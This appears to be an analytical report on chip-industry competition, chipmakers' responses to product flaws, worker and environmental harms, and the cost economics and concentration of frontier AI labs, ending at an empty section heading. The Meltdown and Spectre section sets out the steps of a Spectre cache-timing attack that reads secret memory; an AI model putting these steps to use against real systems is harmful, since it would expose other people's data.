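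Large customers seldom split their orders for long. Apple approached TSMC in 2010 because it wanted to rely less on Samsung, which made its phone processors but also competed with the iPhone. TSMC's Morris Chang accepted half of the order, and even that required the company to borrow $7 billion and put 6,000 people to work on a factory, which it finished in eleven months. Apple then used both foundries, which its chip designers found "nightmarish" to manage. It moved everything to TSMC, knowing that there would be no iPhone if TSMC failed to deliver. A rival that misses a node has to wait until a customer like this starts a new design, then persuade it to take the same risk in depending on the rival.

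### What softened defeat

Foundries that fell behind could survive on revenue from their older factories. In 2010 a third of the wafers in the price survey were made with technology coarser than 250 nanometres, which was well over a decade old. UMC has stayed profitable for years on mature nodes. Even TSMC got about a fifth of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from nodes older than 7 nanometres.

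Old factories can also become scarce. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report, April 2026* (2026) says that since the start of the year, leading foundries in Taiwan, China and South Korea have raised prices for 8-inch wafers, a size that mostly older factories use. It forecasts more increases through the third quarter.

Retreating was still expensive. Revenue per wafer fell at the firms that stopped at 12 or 14 nanometres while TSMC's grew, and those firms missed most of the industry's later growth in phone and AI chips. But GlobalFoundries could abandon 7 nanometres partly because it had an established business to fall back on. A firm in that position has less reason to risk the whole company on the next node than one that would fail if it came second.

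### How Intel lost a three-year lead

Intel led the industry for decades. Before its 10-nanometre node went wrong, it was about three years ahead, according to *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024). It had reached 14 nanometres before TSMC reached 16. Intel planned to make its next generation with the established 193-nanometre lithography and leave the new extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines for later.

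Light at 193 nanometres is too coarse to draw the smallest parts of such a chip in one pass, so Intel had to expose the same layer several times through different masks, sometimes six times for a single feature. Each extra exposure could add defects, and too few chips on each wafer worked. Intel also changed some of the chip's wiring to cobalt. Patel and Koch say Applied Materials, an equipment supplier, had warned Intel that the tools were not ready.

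The delays began in 2015 and lasted for years. TSMC had committed to EUV in 2014, when the masks still had far too many defects and the process was too slow for mass production. ICLE considers Intel's caution reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. EUV would also have forced Intel to work much more closely with outside suppliers, which went against its habit of doing things its own way. Intel had lost its lead by 2020, and AMD, whose processors TSMC was making, took sales from it in personal computers and data centres.

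Intel lost a three-year lead in about five years, even though it had more money than TSMC when the trouble started. The case is good evidence that a leader can fall quickly, but Intel's fall took both a large technical mistake and a competitor ready with something better.

### Where Intel and Samsung stand

Intel tried to recover by going through five nodes in four years. It dropped one of them, 20A, and began mass production of the next, 18A, at the end of 2025. 18A supplies power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires. Intel was the first foundry to sell this, but it has attracted few outside customers. In July 2025 Intel said it might cancel the node after that, 14A, if no big customer signed up. The US government, SoftBank and Nvidia have since invested in the company, and TSMC makes some of Intel's own chips.

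Samsung has had a similar problem. In 2022 it was the first to mass-produce gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel. According to Patel and Koch, the only products were a small chip for mining bitcoin and another for a watch. They say Samsung's yields have been poor since 7 nanometres. ICLE cites reports that in mid-2025 Samsung was about to delay its new Texas factory for lack of customers, until a large order from Tesla made the plant viable. The price cut on Samsung's 2-nanometre wafers came two months later.

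Both firms were first with an important technology and gained little from it. Customers paid for a process that could deliver large numbers of working chips on schedule, and TSMC was usually first at that. TSMC is now letting others go first again. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in October 2026 that the company would adopt the next kind of EUV machine in 2030, later than some rivals, and that waiting would not put it at a disadvantage (张 gives the exchange). Waiting can be expensive if it turns out to be the wrong decision, as it was for Intel.

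### Do the profits last?

ICLE's white paper, by Albrecht, Manne, Teece and Zúñiga, treats each node as a new race, in which chipmakers compete "for the market" rather than within it. The winner earns high profits for a while, spends much of them on the next node, and can lose everything there. They point out that TSMC fell behind at 16 nanometres, so Apple split an iPhone processor between it and Samsung. By 10 nanometres, TSMC was Apple's only supplier again. Samsung's 5-nanometre process also improved enough that Qualcomm used it for some chips. On this view, TSMC's margin and market share are its reward for winning the last race, and regulators are wrong to see them as signs of monopoly.

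The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for tougher antitrust enforcement, considers the industry too concentrated. It blames patent abuse, exclusive deals, cheap money and weak enforcement, and in 2024 it asked the Justice Department to investigate Apple's arrangement with TSMC. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, economists writing in the newsletter *Silicon Continent*, also expect chip suppliers' power to last, but they attribute this to Nvidia and the big cloud companies having multi-year contracts with TSMC that a newcomer could not quickly obtain.

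ICLE publishes its paper as an argument against new regulation. In its usual disclosure, ICLE says that it receives general funding from many companies, some with an interest in the policies it writes about. Teece also developed the theory the paper uses to explain who wins, in which a firm's ability to keep adapting matters more than its existing market share.

The price data support ICLE's argument for any single node, since the Taiwanese premium mostly disappeared within five years of a rival's arrival. The argument is less convincing for the industry as a whole. TSMC has come out ahead at 7, 5 and 3 nanometres in succession. If three equally matched firms had started afresh each time, the chance of the same firm winning all three would be one in nine. That could be luck, but TSMC's margin has also been rising, which fits badly with the idea that competition keeps eroding profits. ICLE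 could answer that each race is open and TSMC keeps winning because it is better.

The two sides would disagree most about what happens if TSMC makes a mistake like Intel's. When Intel stumbled, TSMC and Samsung were both ready to pass it, and GlobalFoundries was still trying. Today only Samsung and Intel could pass TSMC, and neither has enough customers to fund the attempt. ICLE itself expects the number of firms to keep falling. With fewer challengers, a leader can survive a bigger mistake, so its advantage can grow even as the profits from each node fade.

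TSMC's premium on each node fades, but it can look permanent to outsiders because the company introduces a new node every two or three years, well before the premium on the previous one is gone. In the third quarter of 2026, 41% of its wafer revenue came from nodes that had been in volume production for less than four years.

### The size and length of the premium

When a follower entered the market, the gap between its price and the first firm's for identical wafers was 39%. The gap later settled at about 10%, which Byrne and colleagues attribute to quality, so the premium for being first was somewhat under 30 percentage points. The premium is probably higher at the leading edge today, because foundries in 2004–2010 were usually a generation or more behind the best processors and memory chips, and TSMC now has much less competition for the most advanced chips.

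The first firm to reach a node had the market to itself for at least two years. Its advantage then shrank over about five more years, so it lasted roughly seven years in total.

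## What chipmakers spent on preventing harm

A chipmaker that can charge more for several years has money to spend on precautions. Chip companies seldom publish what they spend on preventing harm, so most of the record is of what they paid after something went wrong. They acted within months when a flaw affected buyers who could see it and buy from a competitor, but when the harm fell on factory workers or people living nearby, action took years, and in one case more than a decade.

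### The Pentium that could not divide

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers twice as fast as its predecessor, the 486, because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at a time instead of one. It used a built-in table of 2,048 entries to choose the next part of the answer. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0, so a division that reached one of them came out slightly wrong. Intel said a faulty script had dropped the five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the chip's transistors, found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and traced the omissions to a mathematical mistake.

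About one in nine billion random divisions on Intel's flawed Pentium chip gave a wrong answer, and most of the errors were tiny. In the worst known case, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel found the flaw in its own tests in May 1994, judged it trivial and corrected the design for later chips without telling customers.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, found the Pentium flaw independently while adding up the reciprocals of very large prime numbers. According to Nicely's account, *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), a Pentium and a 486 gave different totals on 4 October 1994. Nicely spent the next weeks ruling out the software and the rest of the computer as the cause, and tested a Pentium on display in an office-supply shop. Intel's support line had no answer, so on 30 October Nicely emailed about a dozen writers and magazines. Three days later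 an Intel manager admitted that the company already knew about the flaw, and two corrected chips arrived the following day.

Other customers had to persuade Intel that their work needed accurate division before it would replace their chips. A trade newspaper reported the flaw on 7 November, and CNN covered it two weeks later. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums and published a study contradicting Intel's claim that the flaw hardly mattered. IBM had a commercial reason to take the flaw seriously, because it made a competing processor, the PowerPC. On 20 December Intel (1994) offered a free replacement to any owner who asked, for as long as they kept the computer. Its chief executive, Andrew Grove, conceded that to some people the earlier policy had "seemed arrogant and uncaring".

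In 1994, Intel set aside $475 million to replace flawed Pentium chips and cover unsold ones, about 13% of the $3.55 billion it spent on research and capital investment that year. Analysts had expected $200–400 million, according to The Moscow Times. Sales of Pentium computers still set records that December, according to Intel's annual report.

Nicely largely agreed with Intel about the risk, and estimated that a wrong result on a Pentium was at least 1,000 times more likely to come from faulty software than from the chip. So Intel spent $475 million on a harm that most buyers would never have experienced. It paid because anyone with a spreadsheet could demonstrate the flaw and because a major customer had stopped shipping Pentium computers. Intel offered to replace the chips seven months after it found the flaw and six weeks after the press reported it.

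The episode seems to have made Intel more open. It began publishing lists of the Pentium's known defects, which it had resisted for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997) reports that Intel acknowledged another flaw that year and said software updates would be enough. In 2011 it recalled a support chip whose disk connections could wear out. CRN's *Lessons Learned* reports that Intel's engineers identified the fault, corrected it and began making replacements within days.

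### How guessing ahead weakened security

Security flaws are harder to classify because the buyer of an insecure chip may never notice the harm, and other people may suffer it too. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which became public in January 2018, came from a design technique that had made processors faster for decades.

A processor can wait several hundred clock cycles for a value to arrive from main memory. If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor predicts the outcome from what happened before and carries on, which is called speculative execution. A correct prediction saves the waiting time. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and starts again from the right place. Any data it loaded while running ahead stays in its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, although designers had assumed that discarding the results left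 no trace.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can use that trace. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading the item there.

1. The attacker asks for valid positions many times, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker asks for a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored, and arranges for the list's length to be slow to arrive.
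3. While it waits, the processor reads the secret byte and uses it to choose which entry to load from a second table. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256 possible entries.
4. The length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards its work. The entry it loaded is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each entry. One comes back much faster than the others, and its position gives the value of the secret byte.

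Repeating these steps can reveal everything in the other program's memory. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data belonging to the browser running it.

Meltdown used the same cache trick to cross a different boundary, the one that stops ordinary programs from reading the operating system's memory. Many Intel processors carried out a forbidden read and blocked it a moment later, after the data had already affected the cache. AMD's processors did not have this flaw, but Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM, whose designs are in most phones.

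Kocher and colleagues blame Spectre on a "longstanding focus in the technology industry on maximizing performance", and the history supports them. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, found that early researchers of speculative execution measured speed and gave little or no thought to security. Randal excuses the early designers because nobody knew of such attacks then, but does not excuse later designers. A researcher had described the risky combination of features in the mid-2000s, more than ten years before Spectre.

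### What the fixes cost

The fixes for existing chips were mostly software changes, and they undid part of the speed gain. The standard defence against Meltdown removes nearly all of the operating system's memory from each program's memory map. The processor then has to switch maps whenever a program makes a request to the operating system, so programs that make many requests slow down the most.

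Simakov, Innus and colleagues (2018) ran early tests on scientific software in *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications*. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports a wider set of tests on Linux with its default protections. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, turned the protections on and off one at a time on eight processors released between 2014 and 2021.

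| Work being done | Source | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific programs on one machine | Simakov and colleagues | 2–3% |
| Scientific programs across several machines | Simakov and colleagues | 5–11% |
| Mixed tests on Linux, Intel processors | *A Systematic Evaluation* | 7–16% |
| Mixed tests on Linux, AMD processors | *A Systematic Evaluation* | 3–4% |
| Constant calls to the operating system, older Intel processors | Behrens | over 30% |
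| Constant calls to the operating system, newest processors | Behrens | under 3% |
| JavaScript in a web browser, old and new processors | Behrens | 15–25% |
| Pure calculation | Behrens | negligible |

The burden of the 2018 processor flaws fell mostly on users. Intel had replaced faulty chips in 1994, but in 2018 owners of existing processors got software updates that slowed their machines. A research team at Google had told Intel about the flaws in June 2017. When the news broke on 3 January 2018, a week before the planned announcement, Intel objected to the words "bug" and "flaw" on the grounds that the chips were working as designed. It said the slowdown "should not be significant" for the average user.

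By the end of January 2019, Intel faced 48 class actions from consumers and three from investors, and it told shareholders that it could not estimate the possible loss. Its revenue for 2018 still rose 13%, to $70.8 billion, and its profit was $21.1 billion. Some of the growth might have come from the fixes, since a data centre whose machines slow down needs more processors to do the same work.

### Why Meltdown got fixed sooner than Spectre

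In late 2018, about 18 months after Google's warning, Intel announced processors with built-in protection against Meltdown. Spectre has lasted much longer, and Randal wrote in 2023 that the protections in current products were "meager".

Hastings (2020), in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security*, attributes the difference between chipmakers' responses to Meltdown and Spectre to competition. Meltdown made headlines, and buyers could avoid it by choosing AMD, so Intel had a strong reason to act. Spectre affected every big manufacturer, and customers wouldn't pay extra for protection they couldn't assess. Hastings calls this a prisoner's dilemma because all the makers would gain if they all fixed the flaw, but any one that gave up speed to fix it alone would lose sales to the others.

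The argument is plausible, but Meltdown was also much easier to fix. A chip can check whether a program is allowed to read data before reading it, while a full defence against Spectre would mean giving up much of what makes processors fast. Behrens's measurements also don't fit the prisoner's dilemma perfectly. Newer Intel processors have hardware support against one main form of Spectre, even though AMD's processors needed protection against it too. The competitive pressure may have come from elsewhere, perhaps from cloud companies that buy processors in bulk and run many customers' programs on the same machine.

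Memory makers had a similar problem in 2014, when researchers showed that a program could alter data it had no permission to access by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row of memory. The makers of memory and the makers of the processors that control it could each have left the repair to the other. Both belonged to JEDEC, a standards body whose members also include large buyers of memory. JEDEC added an optional defence to a standard that year. Attackers later got past the defence on chips from two manufacturers, and JEDEC replaced it with a stricter one. Hastings thinks the buyers' presence probably pushed the committee to take the flaw seriously.

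### Miscarriages in the clean room

Chip factories filter their air to keep dust off the wafers, which does not necessarily protect workers from chemical vapour. In 1988 Harris Pastides and colleagues published the first data on pregnancy among chip workers, from a questionnaire at a Digital Equipment plant in Massachusetts. Women who worked in the fab's photolithography and diffusion areas (diffusion adds traces of other elements to the silicon) reported more miscarriages than women who worked outside the fab.

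Two larger investigations followed, one by the University of California with support from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, and one by Johns Hopkins University, paid for by IBM. Both reported in 1992 that some fab workers had more miscarriages, and both pointed to ethylene-based glycol ethers, solvents in the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers spread on wafers. American companies phased these solvents out over the next few years. The trade body's members had spent money on research that implicated their own factories, which is one of the better examples of voluntary safety spending in the industry's history. But they did so after a published warning, and the women who worked in the factories in the meantime were at risk.

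Miscarriage remained a concern in South Korea after the American findings. *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015) used South Korean health insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 and found an increased risk of miscarriage and menstrual disorders among microelectronics workers aged 20 to 39. A smaller Korean study, *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*, found miscarriage rates of 12.6% among fab workers, 14.5% among workers who packaged finished chips and 11.1% among clerical staff, differences that could have been due to chance. For pregnancies before 2008, though, the odds of miscarriage among packaging workers were about twice those of clerical staff, a result that was barely statistically significant.

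*Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2019) still described the link between the work and miscarriage as controversial. Around one pregnancy in nine ends in miscarriage even among women with no special exposure, so no individual can show that a solvent caused hers. Detecting an added risk takes a study of hundreds or thousands of women, and the employer usually has the records such a study needs.

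### The Samsung cases

Hwang Yu-mi, who had worked at a Samsung chip factory, died of leukaemia in 2007 at the age of 22. Her father, Hwang Sang-gi, founded Banolim, known in English as SHARPS, to campaign for workers who had fallen ill. Courts, the state labour welfare agency and a mediation committee issued rulings over more than ten years, according to an AFP report carried by the news agency BSS.

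Samsung apologised to sick workers and their families in May 2014 but continued to deny that its factories had caused the illnesses, according to the Italian news site stol.it. In July 2018 Samsung and the campaigners agreed to accept whatever the mediator decided (Yonhap, *Samsung to provide up to 150 million won in compensation for victims*, 2018). The terms came out on 1 November, and Samsung formally apologised on 23 November. According to DW's *Samsung deal to compensate factory cancer victims* (2018), the company acknowledged that it had failed to manage health threats. The settlement covers 16 types of cancer, some rarer diseases, miscarriages and congenital illness in workers' children, for people who worked at the plants as far back as 1984.

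Samsung capped payments at 150 million won per case ($133,000, according to Fortune, 2018). SHARPS had counted 240 cases of work-related illness. If all 240 had received the maximum, Samsung would have paid about $32 million, though the settlement was open to people outside that count. The $475 million that Intel set aside for the Pentium would have covered the maximum payment for more than 3,500 workers.

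One of those sums was a maker's cost of replacing a product and the other was compensation that a mediator thought fair, so they are not directly comparable. The gap is still striking, because the Pentium flaw seldom did more than produce a wrong calculation. Sick workers could not affect Samsung's sales the way IBM affected Intel's, and people buying a phone or a memory chip could not tell how the factory had treated its staff.

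### Solvents in the drinking water

Chipmakers also use solvents to clean wafers, and in the 1970s many plants stored the solvents in underground tanks. In December 1981 construction workers found that a tank at Fairchild Semiconductor's plant in south San José was leaking. Solvents had reached a public well about 1,800 feet away, according to *Sites in Reuse in California*, from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The water company stopped pumping, and a local newspaper broke the story the following month. The Mountain View Voice (2016) puts the leak at more than 40,000 gallons. The EPA estimated that the contaminated aquifer supplied drinking water to 65,000 people.

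Residents of the Los Paseos neighbourhood reported 31 birth defects and 34 miscarriages, according to the local news site Metroactive. These reports do not prove that the solvents were the cause, but the publicity they generated led to a $1 billion state clean-up program. According to the Mountain View Voice, companies had told the authorities about leaks, but nothing happened until residents began to connect the contamination with illness.

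Intel made chips in Mountain View from 1968 to 1981, and its underground tanks there probably leaked, as Fairchild's had. EPA's *NPL Site Narrative for Intel Corp. (Mountain View Plant)* says about 270,000 people depended on wells within three miles. In August 1985 the agency ordered Fairchild, Intel and Raytheon to investigate the area's contamination together. Fairchild had drilled more than 100 monitoring wells there by early 1986, according to the EPA.

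The order relied on the Superfund law of 1980, which lets the government make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, including waste they left before the law existed. By the mid-1980s the EPA was dealing with 19 contaminated sites in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, all above the same groundwater basin. Fairchild's San José plant joined the National Priorities List in 1989, eight years after the leak was discovered and six years after the plant closed.

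Companies also began putting chemical pipes inside second pipes, testing regularly for leaks, training staff and setting up emergency teams. Most of these measures cost little compared with drilling a hundred wells. A firm that expected to pay for the clean-up would have had reason to adopt them from the start, but few firms expected to before 1980.

### Who was hurt, and what made the firms act

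| Harm | Who bore it | What changed behaviour | How long it took | Competition at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division flaw | Buyers | Publicity, then IBM's halt to shipments | 7 months from Intel's discovery | Intel dominant |
| Meltdown | Buyers and other users | Publicity and a rival without the flaw | About 18 months to new chips | Intel dominant, AMD competing |
| Spectre | Buyers and other users | Publicity and outside researchers | Only partly fixed by 2023 | All major makers affected |
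| Miscarriages in US fabs | Workers | Health studies | Several years from the 1988 study | Many makers |
| Illness at Samsung | Workers | Families' campaign, courts, a mediator | 11 years | Samsung a leading memory maker |
| Silicon Valley solvents | Neighbours | Residents, the press, regulators | 8 years from discovery to federal listing | Many makers |

Chipmakers responded fastest when the people at risk were customers who could withhold money. Proof also matters and may explain part of the pattern. A spreadsheet could expose the Pentium flaw in seconds, but nobody can trace one worker's leukaemia to one chemical with the same certainty. Spectre suggests that proof alone is not enough. Anyone with the right skills could demonstrate it, but it lasted for years, partly because buyers had no better alternative and partly because it was hard to fix.

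Intel dominated the market for computer processors in both 1994 and 2018, which gave it spare profits and room to delay products but did not reliably make it cautious. Its dominance helped it afford to replace millions of Pentiums. Even so, it did not tell customers about a flaw it already knew of, or offer replacements freely until IBM acted. By 2018 Intel could also have afforded to examine the security of speculative execution after researchers described the danger, but its chips still checked for forbidden reads too late. AMD, a much smaller company, had avoided the problem. That may have been luck rather than caution, so it is weak evidence that smaller firms are more careful.

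The cases from more crowded markets don't suggest that competition improves safety either. Silicon Valley had many chipmakers in the 1970s, and they stored their solvents underground in much the same way. A firm that had paid for safer tanks would have had slightly higher costs and no extra customers. Market structure seems to matter mostly by affecting what buyers can see and whether they have an alternative (for models in which customers pay for safety, see "When a lab has its own reasons to spend on safety"). The pressure to protect workers and neighbours came from researchers, courts, campaigners and the state.

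Six cases are too few to separate these causes. They also leave out any harm chipmakers prevented, since a factory whose tanks never leaked does not appear in the EPA's files.

### Harms that the industry could survive

None of these harms could have ended the chip industry or anything larger. Intel replaced the Pentiums, companies removed the glycol ethers, and water suppliers closed the contaminated wells. Nothing could undo the deaths and lost pregnancies, but the industry and the public could learn from each case in time to protect others.

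Chipmakers had less to gain from being careful early because they could pay for their mistakes later. Intel could judge a flaw to be trivial, misjudge the public's reaction, and reverse its decision in December for 13% of a year's investment. Samsung could dispute its responsibility for 11 years and still settle. If a harm were large enough to destroy the firm, or to leave nobody in a position to sue, no later payment could correct the mistake, and the firm would have to spend the money before anyone was hurt. The closest example from chipmaking is the research into miscarriages that American chipmakers and IBM commissioned, but they did so only after a study had suggested that women were already being harmed.

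## Whether rising costs will leave only a few frontier labs

Preventing harm takes money up front, and how much a lab can spare depends on what it earns and how many rivals it has to keep up with. Rising costs helped reduce the number of companies making leading-edge chips to three. Costs are rising much faster at frontier labs than in chipmaking, but lately the labs' revenue has risen about as fast as their costs, so it isn't obvious that the number of labs has to fall.

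### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Labs seldom publish the cost of training a single model. tmychow estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $63 million, and that a frontier model in 2028 would cost 300 times as much, or $19 billion. GPT-4.5, released in 2025, used about ten times as much physical compute as GPT-4, and continuing the same rate of progress until 2028 would take roughly another thirtyfold increase. On that trend, a training run in 2026 would cost about $2 billion.

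A lab spends far more on research as a whole than on a model's final training run, because it also pays for experiments and for runs that fail. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would leave about $6.5 billion for research and training. Kahn gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing, but that is more than the whole computing bill, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

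Revenue has only recently overtaken these bills. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in about two dollars, with $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of computing costs (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) estimates that by July 2026 the two companies together were earning at a rate of about $100 billion a year.

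Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI data note, puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that pace, its revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year, slightly faster than the fourfold growth in its computing spending.

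### How many labs the market can carry

In the free-entry model used earlier for chips, a market supports √(S/F) firms, where S is what buyers spend in a year and F is one firm's fixed cost for the year. For a lab, F is mostly research computing. Anthropic's annualized second-quarter computing bill is about $22 billion. If 73% of that went on research, as the first-half figures suggest, F is about $16 billion before salaries. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $100 billion a year, so S is at least that much. Adding Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs might bring it to $150 billion, though that is a guess.

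| Assumption | S, a year | F, a year | √(S/F) | Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue only, second-quarter computing | $100 billion | $16 billion | 2.5 | 2 |
| Other labs add $50 billion | $150 billion | $16 billion | 3.1 | 3 |
| The same revenue, third-quarter computing | $150 billion | $29 billion | 2.3 | 2 |
| Labs can compete on a quarter of Anthropic's research budget | $150 billion | $4 billion | 6.1 | 6 |

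The formula gives two or three labs unless a lab can stay competitive while spending much less than Anthropic does. The rough check applied to TSMC, dividing a firm's revenue by its fixed cost, gives a similar answer. Anthropic spent about 35% of its second-quarter revenue on research computing, which gives just under three labs.

The number of frontier labs stays the same as long as costs and revenue grow at the same rate. If costs quadruple every year while revenue only triples, a market that can just support three labs shrinks to two in a little under three years. A 2026 training run costs about an eighth of what Anthropic spends on research computing in a year. If that proportion holds in 2028, when a run may cost $19 billion, a lab's yearly research computing cost, F, would be about $150 billion, and three labs would need combined revenue of nearly $1.4 trillion a year to break even.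 Revenue would have to triple twice in two years to reach that level.

More than three labs are competing now. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. It also finds that the number of developers whose models are the cheapest at their level of quality rose from two to eight in three years. Either most of these labs will fail, or the formula leaves out something that keeps them going.

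### The case that the field will narrow

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that AI tends towards concentration, despite fierce competition at the time. Economies of scale are part of the reason. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so the lab with the most users can have the lowest training cost per user. Labs also benefit from economies of scope, because one general model can write code, summarise documents and answer customers. A lab that has paid to train it can enter each of those markets cheaply.

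Scope matters for the formula because it merges many small markets into one large one, much as foundries pooled the orders of many chip designers. A specialist lab then has to beat a general model built on a far bigger budget. Some have tried, including Cohere, which aimed at business customers, and Magic, which built models that read very long inputs. tmychow thinks AI has improved more through spending on computing than through knowledge of any one field, which leaves little room for specialists.

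Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could tip, meaning that a small lead grows until one firm has nearly the whole market. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how user data could cause this. A better model attracts more use, and the lab trains its next model on what it learns from that use, but old data loses value over time. If a lab's data goes stale faster than it accumulates, small leads fade and several similar labs can coexist. If it accumulates faster, even a tiny lead keeps growing until one lab wins the market, without needing to shut rivals out or sell below cost.

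The result is theoretical, supported by a simulation, and the early history of chatbots doesn't fit the tipping case well. Korinek and Vipra write that in September 2023 OpenAI had a clear technical lead and most of the market. A little over a year later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. On a popular ranking in which people compare two answers to the same request, the top model was expected to beat the second only about 55% of the time. OpenAI still led in users and sales, so it presumably had the most user data, but that had not kept its rivals from catching up. User data may be more valuable now that models carry out long tasks for businesses.

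Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, could also reduce the number of independent labs. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres and trains models. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which sells AI products of its own. Anthropic has committed to pay Google's cloud business $111 billion, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Anthropic's draft prospectus. If chips or electricity ran short, a supplier could serve its own lab first. So far these suppliers have sold to their rivals, probably because the rivals are such large customers.

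### What the concentration indices measure

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates an index of 1,149 for the use of frontier models on 20 July 2026, about the same as nine equal providers would score. It also reports a developer index of about 490 for 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal developers. High-bandwidth memory, which has three makers, scores 4,174.

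These numbers are the best evidence against a shrinking field, but neither measures what labs earn. The usage figure comes from one company, OpenRouter, which lets software developers reach many labs' models through a single connection, so it attracts people who like to switch between models and leaves out businesses that buy directly from a lab. Models from Chinese developers received about 66% of its traffic, which is almost certainly not their share of the world's spending on AI. The developer index counts models released, so a lab that publishes ten minor models weighs more than one that publishes a single excellent model.

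The market looks more concentrated when measured by revenue. Anthropic was earning about $46 billion a year in the second quarter, so it and OpenAI each had roughly half of the $100 billion. Their shares alone would push the index past the 1,800 threshold unless all the other labs together earned more than about $67 billion a year. Google and the rest might earn that much, depending on which of their products count as AI. The market is probably nearer the threshold than the published indices suggest.

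### Who has left and who has come back

Korinek and Vipra's November 2024 list of leaders is a useful baseline. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic held the top four places. The Chinese labs 01.AI, Zhipu AI and Qwen were close behind, and Meta was in the top ten.

Early in 2025, 01.AI stopped training its own very large models and focused on business products. Around the same time DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, released a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best. Meta fell behind in April 2025, when its Llama 4 models disappointed users. It spent that summer hiring researchers for a new unit, which released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. SpaceX absorbed xAI in early 2026.

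Unlike a chipmaker that missed a node, Meta could miss a generation of models and try again a year later, because its advertising business paid for the attempt. The four labs that led in 2024 are all still training models, so most of the turnover has been among those behind them.

### Computing power can be rented

A foundry owns its factory, whereas Anthropic rents most of its computing power from companies that own data centres. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, according to Tully, or 3% of its revenue, compared with 30–50% at TSMC. A new lab can therefore start without building data centres, and a lab that gives up can stop paying when its contracts end. Korinek and Vipra point to xAI, which reached the top three of the ranking 17 months after its founding, as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter.

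Labs can also rent computing power to each other. xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its own models, and Anthropic now rents capacity there for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Parekh reports that the AI business helped SpaceX to its first profit as a public company. GlobalFoundries would have found it much harder to rent a half-finished 7-nanometre line to TSMC, because each foundry runs its own process.

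Renting moves most of the sunk cost to the owners of the data centres, but the labs have taken some of it back by signing long contracts. Anthropic has $630 billion of computing agreements, and Tully reports that it cannot cancel 70% of them by value ($441 billion). Its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026, and many customers without such commitments can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. Anthropic has also started to buy chips and equip data centres that other companies operate, which is closer to how a foundry spends.

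A lab with more computing power than it needed could try to sell some of it, at a price that would depend on why it had too much. A rival that had taken its customers would probably want the capacity, but if demand for AI had fallen everywhere, every lab would be trying to sell at once. Investors seem aware of the danger. In October 2026, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing power for AI, fell more than 30% amid comparisons of infrastructure spending with revenue, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites.

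The money spent on training a model is entirely sunk. In Zhang and Zhang's economic model, each improvement by a rival lowers the value of the models a lab already has, so even the leader has to keep investing to hold its position. Sunk costs make up a smaller share of total costs for labs than for foundries, but the difference is narrowing as labs sign longer contracts and buy more hardware.

### Backers who can bear losses

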